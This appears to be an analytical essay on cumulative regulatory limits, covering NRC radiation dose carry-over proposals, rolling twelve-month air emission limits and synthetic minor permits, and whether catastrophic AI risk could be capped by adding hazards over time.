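For precautions beyond those steps, the NRC plans to issue guidance that would let employers compare the cost with the dose avoided, valued at $5,200 per rem for each person (in 2014 dollars). Suppose a repair would give a worker 8 rem, and a $30,000 lead screen would cut this to 3 rem. Avoiding 5 rem is worth $26,000 by this measure, so the guidance would not require the employer to buy the screen. Under the current rules, 8 rem would exceed the limit, and the employer would have to buy the screen, divide the work or arrange a planned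 special exposure. Under the proposal, the employer could authorise an extension and let the worker receive the 8 rem.

The price is not obviously too low, since at the NRC's risk estimate it works out to about $10 million per death prevented. But the NRC notes that many American plants use much higher figures, so some of them could save money by accepting higher doses.

Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Texas Public Radio that ALARA was a fair idea but had forced companies into increasingly strict measures. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, said that removing ALARA would take away companies' incentive to keep the practices that protect people. The NRC correctly replies that employers may keep their current programmes, but an employer can drop an expensive voluntary precaution when money is short.

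Supporters of looser rules also dispute how harmful low doses are. According to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025), a review by researchers at Idaho National Laboratory found that studies had generally not shown statistically significant harm below 10 rem at low dose rates. That range would cover a whole year's dose at the extended limit. But small effects are hard to detect, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that there is no effect. According to Nuclear News, two large studies of radiation workers have so far found that the risk of some cancers rises in line with total dose, even at low doses.

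### Whether unused dose is an entitlement

E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half-century-old radiation standard* reports that an NRC staff member described the extension as drawing on a pool of unused exposure. This description suggests that the unused exposure belongs to the worker or the employer and would otherwise go to waste.

Under the linear no-threshold model, an extra 9 rem adds about the same risk whether the worker's earlier doses were high or low. Low earlier doses only make the total smaller. Whether the unused dose can be carried forward depends on what the regulator meant by the limit.

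ICRP's limit marks the point at which exposure becomes unacceptable, and doses below it still need a reason. A worker who received 1 rem in a year when the limit was 5 received only what the job required, and did not give up 4 rem to be reclaimed later. Carrying unused dose forward would make sense if a regulator instead decided that a certain total risk was acceptable for the work and did not care when the worker incurred it.

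Nieh's own comparison with driving shows the difference between a limit and an allowance. A driver who keeps to 45 on a 55 mile-per-hour road for four years doesn't earn a year of driving at 110. The comparison is a little unfair to the NRC, because the harm from radiation adds up over the years and the danger of speeding mostly does not. Carry-over is therefore more reasonable for doses than for speeds, but a dose limit is still not an allowance that can be saved for later.

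The formula also gives people credit for years before they worked with radiation, when it is hard to see how they could have saved up an allowance. Someone who has never worked with radiation has a dose of zero for the preceding four years, so a new recruit gets the full 25 rem. As written, the rule would seem to let an employer give that recruit 10 rem in the first year and 10 in the second.

Carrying dose forward also raises the question of whose allowance it is. The worker bears the risk and is better off with a low dose, but the employer decides whether to use the extension and saves the cost of the screen by using it. The proposed text requires the employer to inform the worker but not to obtain consent. Martinez worries that employers might reward workers for taking higher doses, which would make it harder to say that the workers had agreed freely.

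Carry-over could encourage employers to keep doses low, since a rem avoided this year would be available for a difficult repair later. But this incentive is very weak under the proposed limits. A worker who averages 3 rem a year qualifies for the same 10 rem as one who averages 0.1, so the employer gets no extra allowance by reducing the average from 3 to 0.1.

A narrower rule could keep most of the flexibility. The NRC could require written consent, count dose over the whole career and reserve extensions for jobs the employer can't reasonably redesign. But this would bring back much of the paperwork that, in the NRC's view, kept employers from using planned special exposures.

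### Overexposures counted over five years

The proposal also applies a five-year total to unplanned doses. Currently, an employer must report an unplanned dose above the annual limit. Under the proposal, an employer who unintentionally gives a worker an effective dose above 5 rem would have to file this report only if the worker's total for the current year and the previous four exceeded 25 rem. For members of the public, the five-year threshold would be 0.5 rem.

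Suppose the worker who had received 1 rem in each of the preceding four years accidentally receives 12 rem this year. That breaks the annual limit and exceeds the most an employer could have planned, even with an extension. But the five-year total is 16 rem, so the employer would not have to report the dose under this provision. The same would be true of any dose up to 21 rem.

Separate rules on notifying the NRC of incidents would remain largely the same, so the NRC would probably still hear of a sudden accident. But it might not hear of a dose that built up over several months because of faulty ventilation. Such a dose reflects the state of the plant more than the worker's earlier exposure, and the next person to work there could receive just as much. A five-year total is therefore a bad basis for deciding whether a plant needs an inspection, even though it is a reasonable way to judge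 one worker's cancer risk.

### Status of the rule

The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the nuclear industry about $9.5 million a year. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University who broadly supports the proposal, told Nuclear News that this was "quite small" compared with operating costs. If doses rose even slightly, workers might demand higher pay, which could cancel out the savings.

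The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 15 July 2026, and the comment period closed on 31 August. The NRC had apparently not issued a final rule by early October. It expected to issue one within months, according to the Associated Press, and Texas Public Radio reported that the rule could take effect early in 2027. The Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, has already stopped using ALARA.

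## Rolling twelve-month emission limits

American air permits often limit what a plant may release in any twelve consecutive months, with a new total calculated each month. Besides protecting the environment, the limit usually serves a legal purpose: it keeps the plant's emissions below the level at which the law requires a much more demanding review.

### Why a plant accepts a limit

Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs approval before it builds a new source of air pollution. The approval process depends on the source's size, according to *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Where the air meets national standards, a major source must go through a programme called Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD), which requires the best available control technology. Where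 the air fails a standard, a major source must go through a stricter programme, which requires the lowest achievable emission rate. A minor source goes through a state or local programme with fewer federal requirements.

A plant's potential to emit, the most it could release under its design and enforceable permit conditions, decides which process applies. Hunt and Seitz (1989), in *Guidance on Limiting Potential to Emit in New Source Permitting*, a memorandum from two EPA officials, calculate it as

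$$\text{potential to emit} = \text{hourly rate at full capacity} \times \text{share of capacity used} \times \text{hours}$$

If the permit limits neither capacity nor hours, EPA assumes that the plant runs at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of the year.

A boiler that releases 40 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour at full capacity has a potential to emit of 175 tons a year, in American tons of 2,000 pounds. The threshold for a major source is often 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on the type of plant. If the threshold for this boiler is 100 tons, it is a major source even if the owner expects to run it only half the time.

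The owner can avoid major-source review by accepting a limit of 4,750 operating hours in any twelve months, which cuts the potential to emit to 95 tons. EPA calls such a plant a "synthetic minor" source. A "true minor" source would stay below the threshold even if it ran at full capacity all year.

The boiler's owner gives up 46% of the hours in the year. The owner loses little if they never planned to use those hours, and the permit should be quicker and cheaper to obtain.

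### Why a tonnage limit was not enough

A simpler permit, which stated a limit of 95 tons a year and left the owner to decide how to meet it, would not reduce the plant's potential to emit under the 1987 and 1988 rulings in *United States v. Louisiana-Pacific Corporation* by Alfred Arraj, a federal judge in Colorado. The company's permit limited carbon monoxide to 78 tons a year and volatile organic compounds, which help to form smog, to 101.5 tons.

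Judge Arraj's main objection was that a blanket limit on actual emissions would be "virtually impossible" to verify. By contrast, an inspector can check hours of operation or fuel use from purchasing records, production records and the testimony of managers.

He also relied on the history of EPA's definition of potential to emit. The agency had once calculated it as if a plant had no pollution controls. In 1979 a federal appeals court told EPA to take account of controls already in place, and in 1980 EPA decided to count enforceable limits on operation as well. A limit on tonnage alone was neither a pollution control nor a limit on operation. Arraj added that counting it would defeat Congress's purpose in creating the PSD programme.

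Hunt and Seitz turned the ruling into national guidance. They required a limit to be federally enforceable, meaning it came from a permit or programme that EPA had approved. It also had to be "enforceable as a practical matter", so that an inspector could check whether the plant had complied. A permit should therefore restrict something like operating hours, fuel, raw materials or output, or require pollution controls that meet a stated standard. It should also require the records needed to check those conditions.

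One example is a workshop that can use 15,000 gallons of coating a month. At 3 pounds of volatile compounds per gallon, its potential to emit is 270 tons a year, above a threshold of 250. A limit of 20.5 tons of emissions a month would not normally count as restricting its potential to emit, even though it adds up to only 246 tons a year. A limit of 13,500 gallons of coating a month would count, because it keeps emissions to 243 tons a year and an inspector can check it against the amount of coating bought.

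Pollution controls need similar checks. If the share of dust a filter removes falls from 99% to 97%, the plant's dust emissions triple. Hunt and Seitz therefore wanted permits to state the operating conditions on which the 99% depended, or to require instruments that continuously measure the smoke's opacity.

They allowed emission limits to replace operating limits in two situations. If suitable operating conditions for pollution controls were too hard to specify, a permit could set a short-term emission limit, such as pounds per hour, and require a continuous monitor. A coating workshop whose products varied unpredictably could use an emission limit if it calculated its emissions every day. These exceptions suggest that the problem with blanket tonnage limits was the lack of frequent measurement.

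### One month, or twelve months rolled monthly

Even a limit on hours can be hard to enforce if it covers too long a period. At a meeting in Denver in January 1986, EPA staff from headquarters and all ten regional offices agreed that the period should generally be no longer than one month.

EPA's *Time Frames for Determination of Applicability to New Source Review* (1986) explains how an annual limit can delay enforcement. Under the law at that time, as the memorandum describes it, EPA had to send a notice of violation and could issue an order or go to court only if the violation continued for more than 30 days after the notice. With an annual limit, an inspector might have to wait most of a year to establish a violation before EPA could send the notice.

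In the memorandum, EPA accepted longer periods for plants that could not use a monthly limit, if the periods rolled. With a limit on any 365 consecutive days, for example, an inspector can check a new total every day. The longest period EPA would accept was twelve months, rolled forward monthly.

Hunt and Seitz kept this policy in 1989 and said calendar-year limits were acceptable "under no circumstances". One of their examples is a boiler with monthly limits on fuel, a limit on the fuel's sulphur content and a limit of 8,000 operating hours a year. The annual limit on hours did not count, so the boiler remained a major source. A limit of 666 hours a month would have solved the problem, although it allows almost the same total, 7,992 hours a year.

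They reserved longer rolling limits for plants with "substantial and unpredictable" changes in production. In *Use of Long Term Rolling Averages to Limit Potential to Emit*, Rasnic (1992), another EPA official, applied this test to nine kinds of plant. An emergency generator passes easily because nobody knows when the power will fail. A printing press that is busy with Christmas cards usually fails because its busy season is predictable. Its permit can instead set a higher monthly limit for that season and a lower one for the rest of the year.

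An asphalt plant that closes each winter can have low winter limits for the same reason. Rasnic required the plant to show that it needed more flexibility. The long rolling limit was therefore meant to be an exception, much like five-year averaging for radiation workers in the European Union.

### A 95-ton limit month by month

To update a rolling total, the owner adds the latest month and subtracts the same month a year earlier:

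$$T_m = T_{m-1} + e_m - e_{m-12}$$

Here $T_m$ is the total for the twelve months ending in month $m$, and $e_m$ is that month's emissions.

Suppose the boiler's limit is 95 tons. Last year it ran for 375 hours every month, releasing 7.5 tons a month and 90 tons in all. In January the owner starts running it for 500 hours a month, which releases 10 tons a month.

| Month | Emissions (tons) | Latest twelve months (tons) | Calendar year so far (tons) |
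|---|---|---|---|
| December | 7.5 | 90 | 90 |
| January | 10 | 92.5 | 10 |
| February | 10 | 95 | 20 |
| March | 10 | 97.5 | 30 |
| April | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| September | 10 | 112.5 | 90 |
| October | 10 | 115 | 100 |

The boiler exceeds the rolling limit in March but would not exceed a calendar-year limit until October. It would exceed a monthly limit of 395 hours, or 7.9 tons, in January. But a monthly limit would also prevent the owner from running the boiler for 500 hours in any month, however little it ran in the others.

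To get back within the rolling limit in April, the owner would have to cut that month's emissions to 5 tons, or 250 hours of operation. Under a calendar-year limit, the total would reset to zero on 1 January without any cut. If EPA sent a notice of violation in mid-December, the plant might be back within its limit before the 30 days were over.

A calendar-year limit also permits a burst of emissions across the boundary between two periods, as fixed five-year blocks do for radiation doses. Suppose a larger plant can release 50 tons a month. It could stay idle until November, release 95 tons by the end of December and another 95 in January and February, then close for the rest of the year. Each calendar year would total 95 tons, but the plant would have released 190 tons in four months, twice what a rolling limit allows in twelve months.

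### The first year

If a permit applies a rolling twelve-month limit only to complete twelve-month periods, a new boiler's emissions aren't checked against the limit until it has run for a year. By then it could have released 175 tons, even though it is permitted as a 95-ton source.

Rasnic considered it reasonable for permits to include interim limits for the first year. For example, a permit could allow the boiler a total of 30 tons by the end of the third month, 55 by the end of the sixth, 75 by the end of the ninth and 95 by the end of the twelfth. He left the method to the permitting agency, which should consider how close the plant's allowed emissions are to the threshold and how much monitoring the plant needs.

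Less than three weeks later, another remedy emerged in a case involving Koch Refining in Minnesota. Koch wanted a single 365-day limit, rolling forward daily, for 59 existing heaters because their fuel use varied unpredictably. In *Policy Determination on Limiting Potential to Emit*, Rasnic (1992) wrote that such a limit might be justified, partly because Koch seemed willing to count emissions from the year before the heaters started up under the new arrangement. The limit would then be enforceable from the first day.

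Suppose the heaters had released 90 tons in the previous year and the limit was 95. Koch would start with only 5 tons to spare, and would gain more only as older months dropped out of the twelve-month total.

This remedy works for equipment that already has an emissions record. A new plant emitted nothing in the year before it opened, so counting that year would let it emit the full 95 tons at once. The NRC's proposed dose extension gives a new recruit the same unearned allowance. Interim limits are therefore better for new plants.

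Koch's request also shows how much measurement a flexible limit can require. The company proposed to meter the fuel at every heater and analyse the sulphur in its oil daily. It also wanted a single limit for more than 150 storage tanks. Rasnic was willing to accept this if the company calculated the tanks' emissions every day. Otherwise, EPA would assume every tank was in maximum use.

### Sham permits

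An owner can also accept a limit without intending to comply with it. A minor-source permit lets construction start sooner, and the owner can ask for a higher limit once the plant is running.

Hunt and Seitz describe a company that wants to add a 12.5-megawatt generating unit to a large plant. It applies for a minor-source permit that limits the unit to 240 hours a year, less than 3% of the time. But the unit is designed to supply baseload power, which means running almost continuously. The limit is enforceable in practice, because an inspector could easily check the hours, but the permit is still a sham because the company does not plan to operate that way. EPA treats such a permit as void from the start.

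The evidence often comes from what the company has told others. It may have promised more production in a loan application than the permit allows, or forecast sales to shareholders that the plant could not supply within its limit. An application for a major-source permit at about the same time is also strong evidence. EPA also looks at whether the project would make financial sense if it ran at the permitted level for at least a year.

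An owner's plans can change in good faith, and federal rules provide for that. If a plant becomes a major source only because the regulator later relaxes its limit, it must go through PSD as though construction had not yet begun. The boiler's owner could ask for 6,000 hours instead of 4,750, but might then have to install expensive controls on a finished plant. This makes it less attractive to promise to stay within a limit and then exceed it, even when nobody can prove what the owner originally intended.

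### Gas turbines in Memphis

These rules have become important recently because some data centres generate their own electricity with gas turbines. In July 2025 the health department of Shelby County, Tennessee, issued a permit for 15 turbines at a Memphis data centre owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The turbines can generate up to 247 megawatts.

*xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center* reports that the permit requires pollution controls and sets separate rolling twelve-month limits for several pollutants.

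| Pollutant | Limit over twelve months (tons) |
|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 87 |
| Carbon monoxide | 94 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 85 |
| Particulate matter | 73 |
| All hazardous air pollutants | nearly 14 |
| Formaldehyde, included in the line above | 9.8 |

Every limit is below 100 tons. The formaldehyde limit is 9.8 tons, just under the 10 tons at which federal law treats a plant as a major source of a single hazardous pollutant.

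Spread evenly over the year, 87 tons of nitrogen oxides is about 20 pounds an hour from all 15 turbines together. If the controls failed and emissions rose tenfold, the turbines would release 2.4 tons a day and would use up a full year's allowance in 36 days.

An hourly limit with a continuous monitor would reveal such a failure almost at once. According to *Primary documents*, an unsigned web page that cites the county's evaluation of the application, the permit sets no hourly limit on nitrogen oxides and requires no continuous monitor for them, and the company records the rolling total monthly. That source is weak, but if it is correct, the rolling limit depends heavily on the company's calculations and on other checks that the controls are working.

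The permit holder later asked to convert the construction permit into an operating permit and reduce the number of turbines from 15 to 12. Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* states that the change is not subject to PSD.

E&E News' *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* reports that xAI had operated as many as 35 turbines at the site without permits. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups appealed against the permit, arguing that the county should have treated the project as a major modification of an existing plant rather than a new minor source.

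The starting point matters because an existing major source has a lower threshold for additions. That threshold is 40 tons a year for nitrogen oxides, so an extra 87 tons would exceed it unless the company received credit for removing old turbines. The result depends on whether the regulator counts what happened before the permit, as it does in the first year of a rolling limit.

In April 2026 the NAACP (2026) sued xAI over 27 other turbines in Mississippi that also had no permit, alleging that they could release more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is about 63 tons per turbine, compared with about 6 under the Memphis permit. The turbines may differ in size, and the higher figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, but pollution controls and enforceable limits can greatly reduce potential to emit.

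### Current policy

The 1989 guidance is still in use. EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* page, updated on 1 October 2026, lists it as a resource for companies that need permits.

The same page recommends a more lenient calculation for emergency generators. EPA normally assumes they could run for 500 hours a year instead of all 8,760. A generator that releases 40 pounds an hour therefore has a potential to emit of 10 tons a year instead of 175.

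Some emergency engines may also run for up to 50 hours a year outside emergencies. During hot weather in 2026, the Energy Department ordered some grid operators to call on backup generators at data centres as a last resort. EPA treats the hours run under those orders as emergency operation, so they do not count towards the 50. Excluding them resembles leaving emergency doses out of a radiation worker's total.

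EPA may also make it harder for outsiders to check minor-source permits. Federal rules require a 30-day public comment period for these permits. In July 2026 EPA proposed letting state and local agencies decide whether to invite comments. It argued that the Clean Air Act requires public participation for major sources but not for minor ones, and that comments on minor sources are not generally necessary to meet air-quality standards.

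That argument is stronger for true minor sources than for synthetic ones. A small rock crusher can't become a major source by running longer, whereas a large turbine plant may be minor only because of the limits in its permit. Neighbours who read a draft permit might notice that it requires no monitoring to check a limit, or that the company has promised its investors more power than the permit allows.

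### Making a 30-day limit as strict as an hourly one

A twelve-month limit determines which review a plant must go through, but it does little to protect people from a short burst of pollution. Sulphur dioxide, for example, can trigger asthma symptoms within minutes. The 1986 memorandum includes a warning that its averaging periods were not meant for judging compliance with emission limits.

Since 2010 the American standard for sulphur dioxide has been 75 parts per billion (ppb), measured over one hour. Regulators take the highest hourly reading of each day, find the 99th percentile of those readings for the year, and average that figure over three years. With a full year of data, the 99th percentile is the fourth-highest day, so an area can exceed 75 ppb on three days a year and still meet the standard.

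EPA used to recommend that emission limits cover a period no longer than that of the standard they support, which for the 1-hour SO2 standard would mean an hourly limit. Companies objected that emissions vary with the sulphur in the coal and the load on the plant, and that a brief peak was very unlikely to coincide with the weather that produces the worst air quality. EPA's *Guidance for 1-Hour SO2 Nonattainment Area SIP Submissions* (2014) accepted averages of up to 30 days, as long as states lowered the limit to compensate.

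The calculation starts with a computer model of how the plant's smoke spreads, which gives the highest constant hourly emission rate at which the area would still meet the standard. EPA calls this rate the critical emission value. In one EPA example, the average of the fourth-highest days over five years comes to about 77 ppb, just over the standard, so the plants in the model would have to emit slightly less.

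The state then needs hourly emissions for at least three to five years of stable operation, with the pollution controls the plant will use in future. From these data it calculates every 30-day average. It compares the 99th percentile of those averages with the 99th percentile of the hourly figures, and lowers the limit by the same ratio:

$$L_{30} = C \times \frac{P_{99}(\text{30-day averages})}{P_{99}(\text{hourly emissions})}$$

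where $C$ is the critical emission value and $L_{30}$ is the new limit. Suppose $C$ is 1,000 pounds an hour. If the 99th percentile is 840 pounds for the 30-day averages and 1,200 for single hours, the ratio is 0.7 and the 30-day limit is 700 pounds an hour.

A plant with steady emissions has a ratio close to 1, so the limit on its average is close to its hourly limit. Sharp peaks lower the ratio because they raise the hourly percentile more than they raise the averages. A plant that needs more flexibility therefore has to keep its average emissions lower.

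The ratio can be badly distorted if the pollution controls break down during the period the data cover. Suppose a plant normally averages 400 pounds an hour and never exceeds 600, but its controls fail for ten days in three years and it releases 3,000 pounds an hour. Those ten days make up less than 1% of the hours, so the hourly 99th percentile is still no more than 600. But a 30-day average that includes all ten days is about 1,270, and there are enough of these averages to make that the 99th percentile. The ratio is then more than 2, and the formula would raise the limit instead of lowering it.

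EPA warns about such cases and suggests using typical ratios from similar plants instead. The state therefore has to check the data before using the formula.

A 30-day limit also needs better monitoring. An ordinary test in the chimney lasts about three hours, and after a bad result the owner could argue that emissions were low for the rest of the month. EPA expects most plants with long averaging periods to have continuous monitors, though some smaller plants may be able to rely on frequent tests of the sulphur in their fuel.

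### Hours above the safe rate

Environmental groups objected that a limit averaged over a long period lets a plant exceed the critical emission value in some hours. If those hours coincide with bad weather, the plant could cause a violation while complying with its permit. The groups argued that only an hourly limit at the critical value could rule this out.

EPA accepts that this could happen but considers it unlikely. It expects a plant to need much the same controls under either limit, so its emissions should follow much the same pattern. It also argues that the lower average will prevent some bad days while allowing others.

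EPA's *Air Plan Approval; New Hampshire* (2017), a proposal to approve limits for the Merrimack power station, gives a hypothetical example in which a plant that always releases 1,000 pounds an hour just meets the standard. The table compares its five worst days with the same days under a 30-day limit of 700 pounds.

| Day | Air at 1,000 pounds an hour (ppb) | Emissions under the 30-day limit (pounds an hour) | Air under the 30-day limit (ppb) |
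|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 800 | 80 |
| 2 | 90 | 1,100 | 99 |
| 3 | 80 | 500 | 40 |
| 4 | 75 | 900 | 67.5 |
| 5 | 70 | 1,200 | 84 |

The fifth day now exceeds 75 ppb, and the third no longer does. The fourth-highest value falls from 75 to 67.5 ppb, so the area meets the standard by a wider margin.

The example is not decisive, because changing the figure for one day reverses the result. If the plant had released 1,000 pounds on the third day instead of 500, the fourth-highest daily value would have been 80 ppb, above the 75 ppb standard. EPA relies more on a statistical analysis using data from real plants, which found that a suitably lowered 30-day limit was likely to give better air quality than constant emissions at the critical value.

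EPA's argument is much stronger if emissions peak because of random changes in the coal than if they peak when the weather disperses pollution poorly. A power station may burn the most coal during a heatwave, when the air can also be still. The ratio in EPA's formula compares emissions only with other emissions, so it can't reflect such a link.

EPA also argues that the Clean Air Act, which requires a state's plan to "provide for attainment" of the standard, demands adequate confidence, not certainty. Unusual weather can cause even a plan with hourly limits to fail. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld the sulphur dioxide standard, including the method of judging compliance by the fourth-highest day. The ruling supports EPA's point that a single bad hour is not a violation. But it came two years before the guidance, so it did not decide whether a 30-day limit is good enough.

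An additional limit on hourly emissions would address much of the environmental groups' objection. EPA recommends such limits especially for plants with pollution controls, because emissions can jump when the controls fail. A state can cap the hourly peak somewhat above the critical value, restrict how often the plant exceeds that value, or require the plant to run its controls. For the Portland power station in Pennsylvania, EPA combined an hourly limit in pounds with a 30-day limit on emissions per unit of fuel energy.

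In the example above, an hourly cap of 1,500 pounds would keep the fourth-highest day to 112.5 ppb even if the plant reached the cap on all five days. The 30-day limit alone would allow a far higher peak, because a plant that averages 700 pounds an hour may release 504,000 pounds in a month, and the limit doesn't require it to spread them out.

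## Whether AI risk can be added up like a dose

Dose records add up millisieverts, and air permits add up tons. A similar limit on catastrophic AI risk would have to add up probabilities. The arithmetic is simple and exact, but deciding what to record is much harder, because nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened, and some dangers end once people have survived them.

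### Existing proposals

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project dated August 2026, contains the clearest numerical limit. In its example, each company must incur less than 1% existential risk (the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) each month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk for a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The cap doesn't limit the total over time, so a company that incurred 0.9% in January could incur another 0.9% in every later month.

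Other researchers treat tolerable risk as a budget. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) would let developers "spend" risk on different capabilities up to a stated tolerance. Its fictional example limits the risk of large economic damage to 1% a year. *CENTRY* (2026) divides a budget among an AI system's datasets, hardware and models. This budget limits the risk that the components carry at any given moment, rather than a total that builds up over time, so removing a risky component makes its share available again.

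METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers mostly use capability thresholds to decide what is acceptable, whereas aviation and British nuclear limits specify a number and a period. Under one developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the test is how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. Such a threshold doesn't produce a yearly figure that a regulator could add up over time.

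In July 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote that no existing law required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but the economist Li Gan points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that it sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

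The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) uses a twelve-month period, but it counts harm that has already occurred, such as the deaths of 100 or more people. A developer that took a 5% risk of catastrophe would owe nothing under that test if no such harm occurred.

Experts have not agreed on suitable numbers either. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) polled 166 experts in 2024. They generally wanted several types of threshold, set by more than one kind of institution, but what the thresholds should be remained unclear. So there seems to be no working example yet of a running total of catastrophic AI risk.

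### Survival multiplies and hazards add

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% in each of twelve months. The chance of getting through one month is 0.999, so the chance of a catastrophe at some point in the year is

$$1 - 0.999^{12} = 1.19\%$$

This is slightly less than the 1.2% that simple addition gives, because April's risk counts only if no catastrophe has happened by the end of March. ICRP's lifetime cancer risks rise slightly less than proportionally with dose for the same reason.

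A quantity called hazard removes the discrepancy. The hazard of a period is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that no catastrophe occurs in it. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, so hazards add exactly:

$$H_i = -\ln(1 - p_i), \qquad H = H_1 + H_2 + \dots + H_n, \qquad P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of catastrophe in period $i$, given that none has happened before, and $P$ is the probability over all the periods.

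| Risk each month | Simple sum over a year | Total hazard | Actual risk over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.012 | 1.19% |
| 1% | 12% | 0.121 | 11.4% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.615 | 46% |
| 10% | 120% | 1.264 | 72% |

In the top row, the correction is far too small to matter. Engineers who compare hundreds of risks often round each one to the nearest power of ten, according to MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025). In the bottom row, simple addition gives an impossible answer.

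Small monthly risks also add up to large totals. The AI Futures Project considers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. It supposes, as an example, that this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might cut the chance to about 40%, which the group converts to roughly 1% a month for each of three companies.

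If three companies each run a 1% risk a month for 18 months, the total risk is about 42%. But the regulation is supposed to slow development, and if that extended the period to 30 months, the same monthly risk would give a total of about 60%.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds the same weakness in a model based on these figures. A monthly ceiling of 0.0492 on industry-wide hazard, with a 30-month deadline, guarantees only that the chance of catastrophe stays below 77.2%. The risk in his simulations can be much lower, at 8% or less under one policy, because the hazard can stay below the ceiling. He notes that a budget for total hazard would limit the probability directly.

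Adding up doses relies on the biological assumption that cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose. Hazards can be added using only the rules of probability, as long as each new hazard estimate reflects what people have learned by then.

That condition matters when nobody knows how dangerous the technology is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI development carries a 20% risk every year, and a 50% chance that it carries none. The risk in the first year is 10%. The total risk over ten years is 45%, not the 65% that results from entering 10% every year. Each safe year makes it more likely that AI development carries no risk, so the entry should fall to 8.9% in the second year and, after ten safe years, to 1.9% in the eleventh. This assumes that the danger itself stays constant, which is doubtful while developers keep building stronger models.

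AI hazards also affect one another, whereas a welder's radiation dose in March has no effect on the radiation field in April. A developer's choices in one month can change the danger for years. Gan distinguishes the hazard of operating an AI system, which builds up for as long as the system exists, from the hazard of creating a stronger one. Safety research reduces both in all later months.

Slowing down to meet a monthly ceiling can raise the total risk, because the developer spends longer operating dangerous models. If safety research is half as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, the ceiling raises the chance of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points. This estimate depends heavily on the length of the full-speed period, and the increase disappears when he doubles that period to 36 months. Still, a radiation limit can't raise a worker's total dose in this way, since a lower dose every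 year always gives a lower total.

### Measured doses and estimated risks

A dosimeter records the dose a worker has received, but an assessor has to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe beforehand, because a single failure may be irreversible.

The estimates vary widely and often cover different things. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Spread evenly, 10% in a decade is a hazard of about 0.01 a year. Axios also reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, but it gives no period, so his figure can't be converted into a yearly hazard.

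Averaging the estimates does not remove the disagreement. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the average is 3.7%, well above a 1% cap. If the most pessimistic assessor resigns, the average falls to 0.55% and the company complies, although its work hasn't changed. The median of the three estimates is 1%, which is at the cap. Whoever picks the assessors and the averaging method therefore has a lot of control over the result.

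Experience corrects estimates of catastrophic AI risk very slowly. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly risk at 0.1% and another at 1%. Both expect the coming year to pass without a catastrophe, so a safe year raises the odds that the first is right by less than 1%. Doubling those odds would take about 77 safe years. Near misses could settle the disagreement sooner, but only if the assessors agree on how close each one came to disaster.

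A dosimeter also picks up radiation from a source nobody knew about, whereas an AI risk assessor can count only the scenarios someone has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes many potential AI harms as "not only unobserved but unanticipated" and calls this the central limitation of current risk analysis. It proposes having one group invent detailed scenarios and another estimate their likelihood. This should reduce the number of scenarios that are missed, but it can't show that none are missing.

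The closest nuclear precedent is the limit on reactor accidents, because engineers estimate that risk in advance too. *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists American limits of one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation and one large release of radioactivity in 100,000. Engineers can estimate these risks by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, another LessWrong post, argues that risk estimates rely much more on modelling in nuclear safety than in AI, where they depend mainly on what the experts already believe.

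*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction by AI is too unlike any past event for statistics to help estimate its probability, and that no theory exists for calculating it. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's risk report on AI companies contains no quantitative estimates.

These objections are a bigger problem for a running total than for some other uses of risk estimates. Assessors who can't tell whether a project's risk is 0.1% or 1% may still agree that switching off its monitoring would double that risk, which is enough to compare running the project with and without monitoring. A cumulative cap, however, depends on the absolute figures. If every entry is ten times too high or every entry is ten times too low, the total will be wrong by about the same factor.

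### Whether a survived risk counts as spent

Suppose developer A ran a 5% risk of catastrophe last year, developer B ran a 0.1% risk, and no catastrophe occurred. This year each plans a project with a 0.5% risk. Under a cap of 0.055 on each developer's total hazard, A would have to cancel its project, while B could go ahead. But the two projects are equally dangerous, and cancelling A's would not change the risk it ran last year.

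A radiation worker's past dose may still cause cancer decades later. If radiation caused cancer either within a week or never, a worker who was still healthy after a week would face no further risk from the dose, and there would be little medical reason for a lifetime cap.

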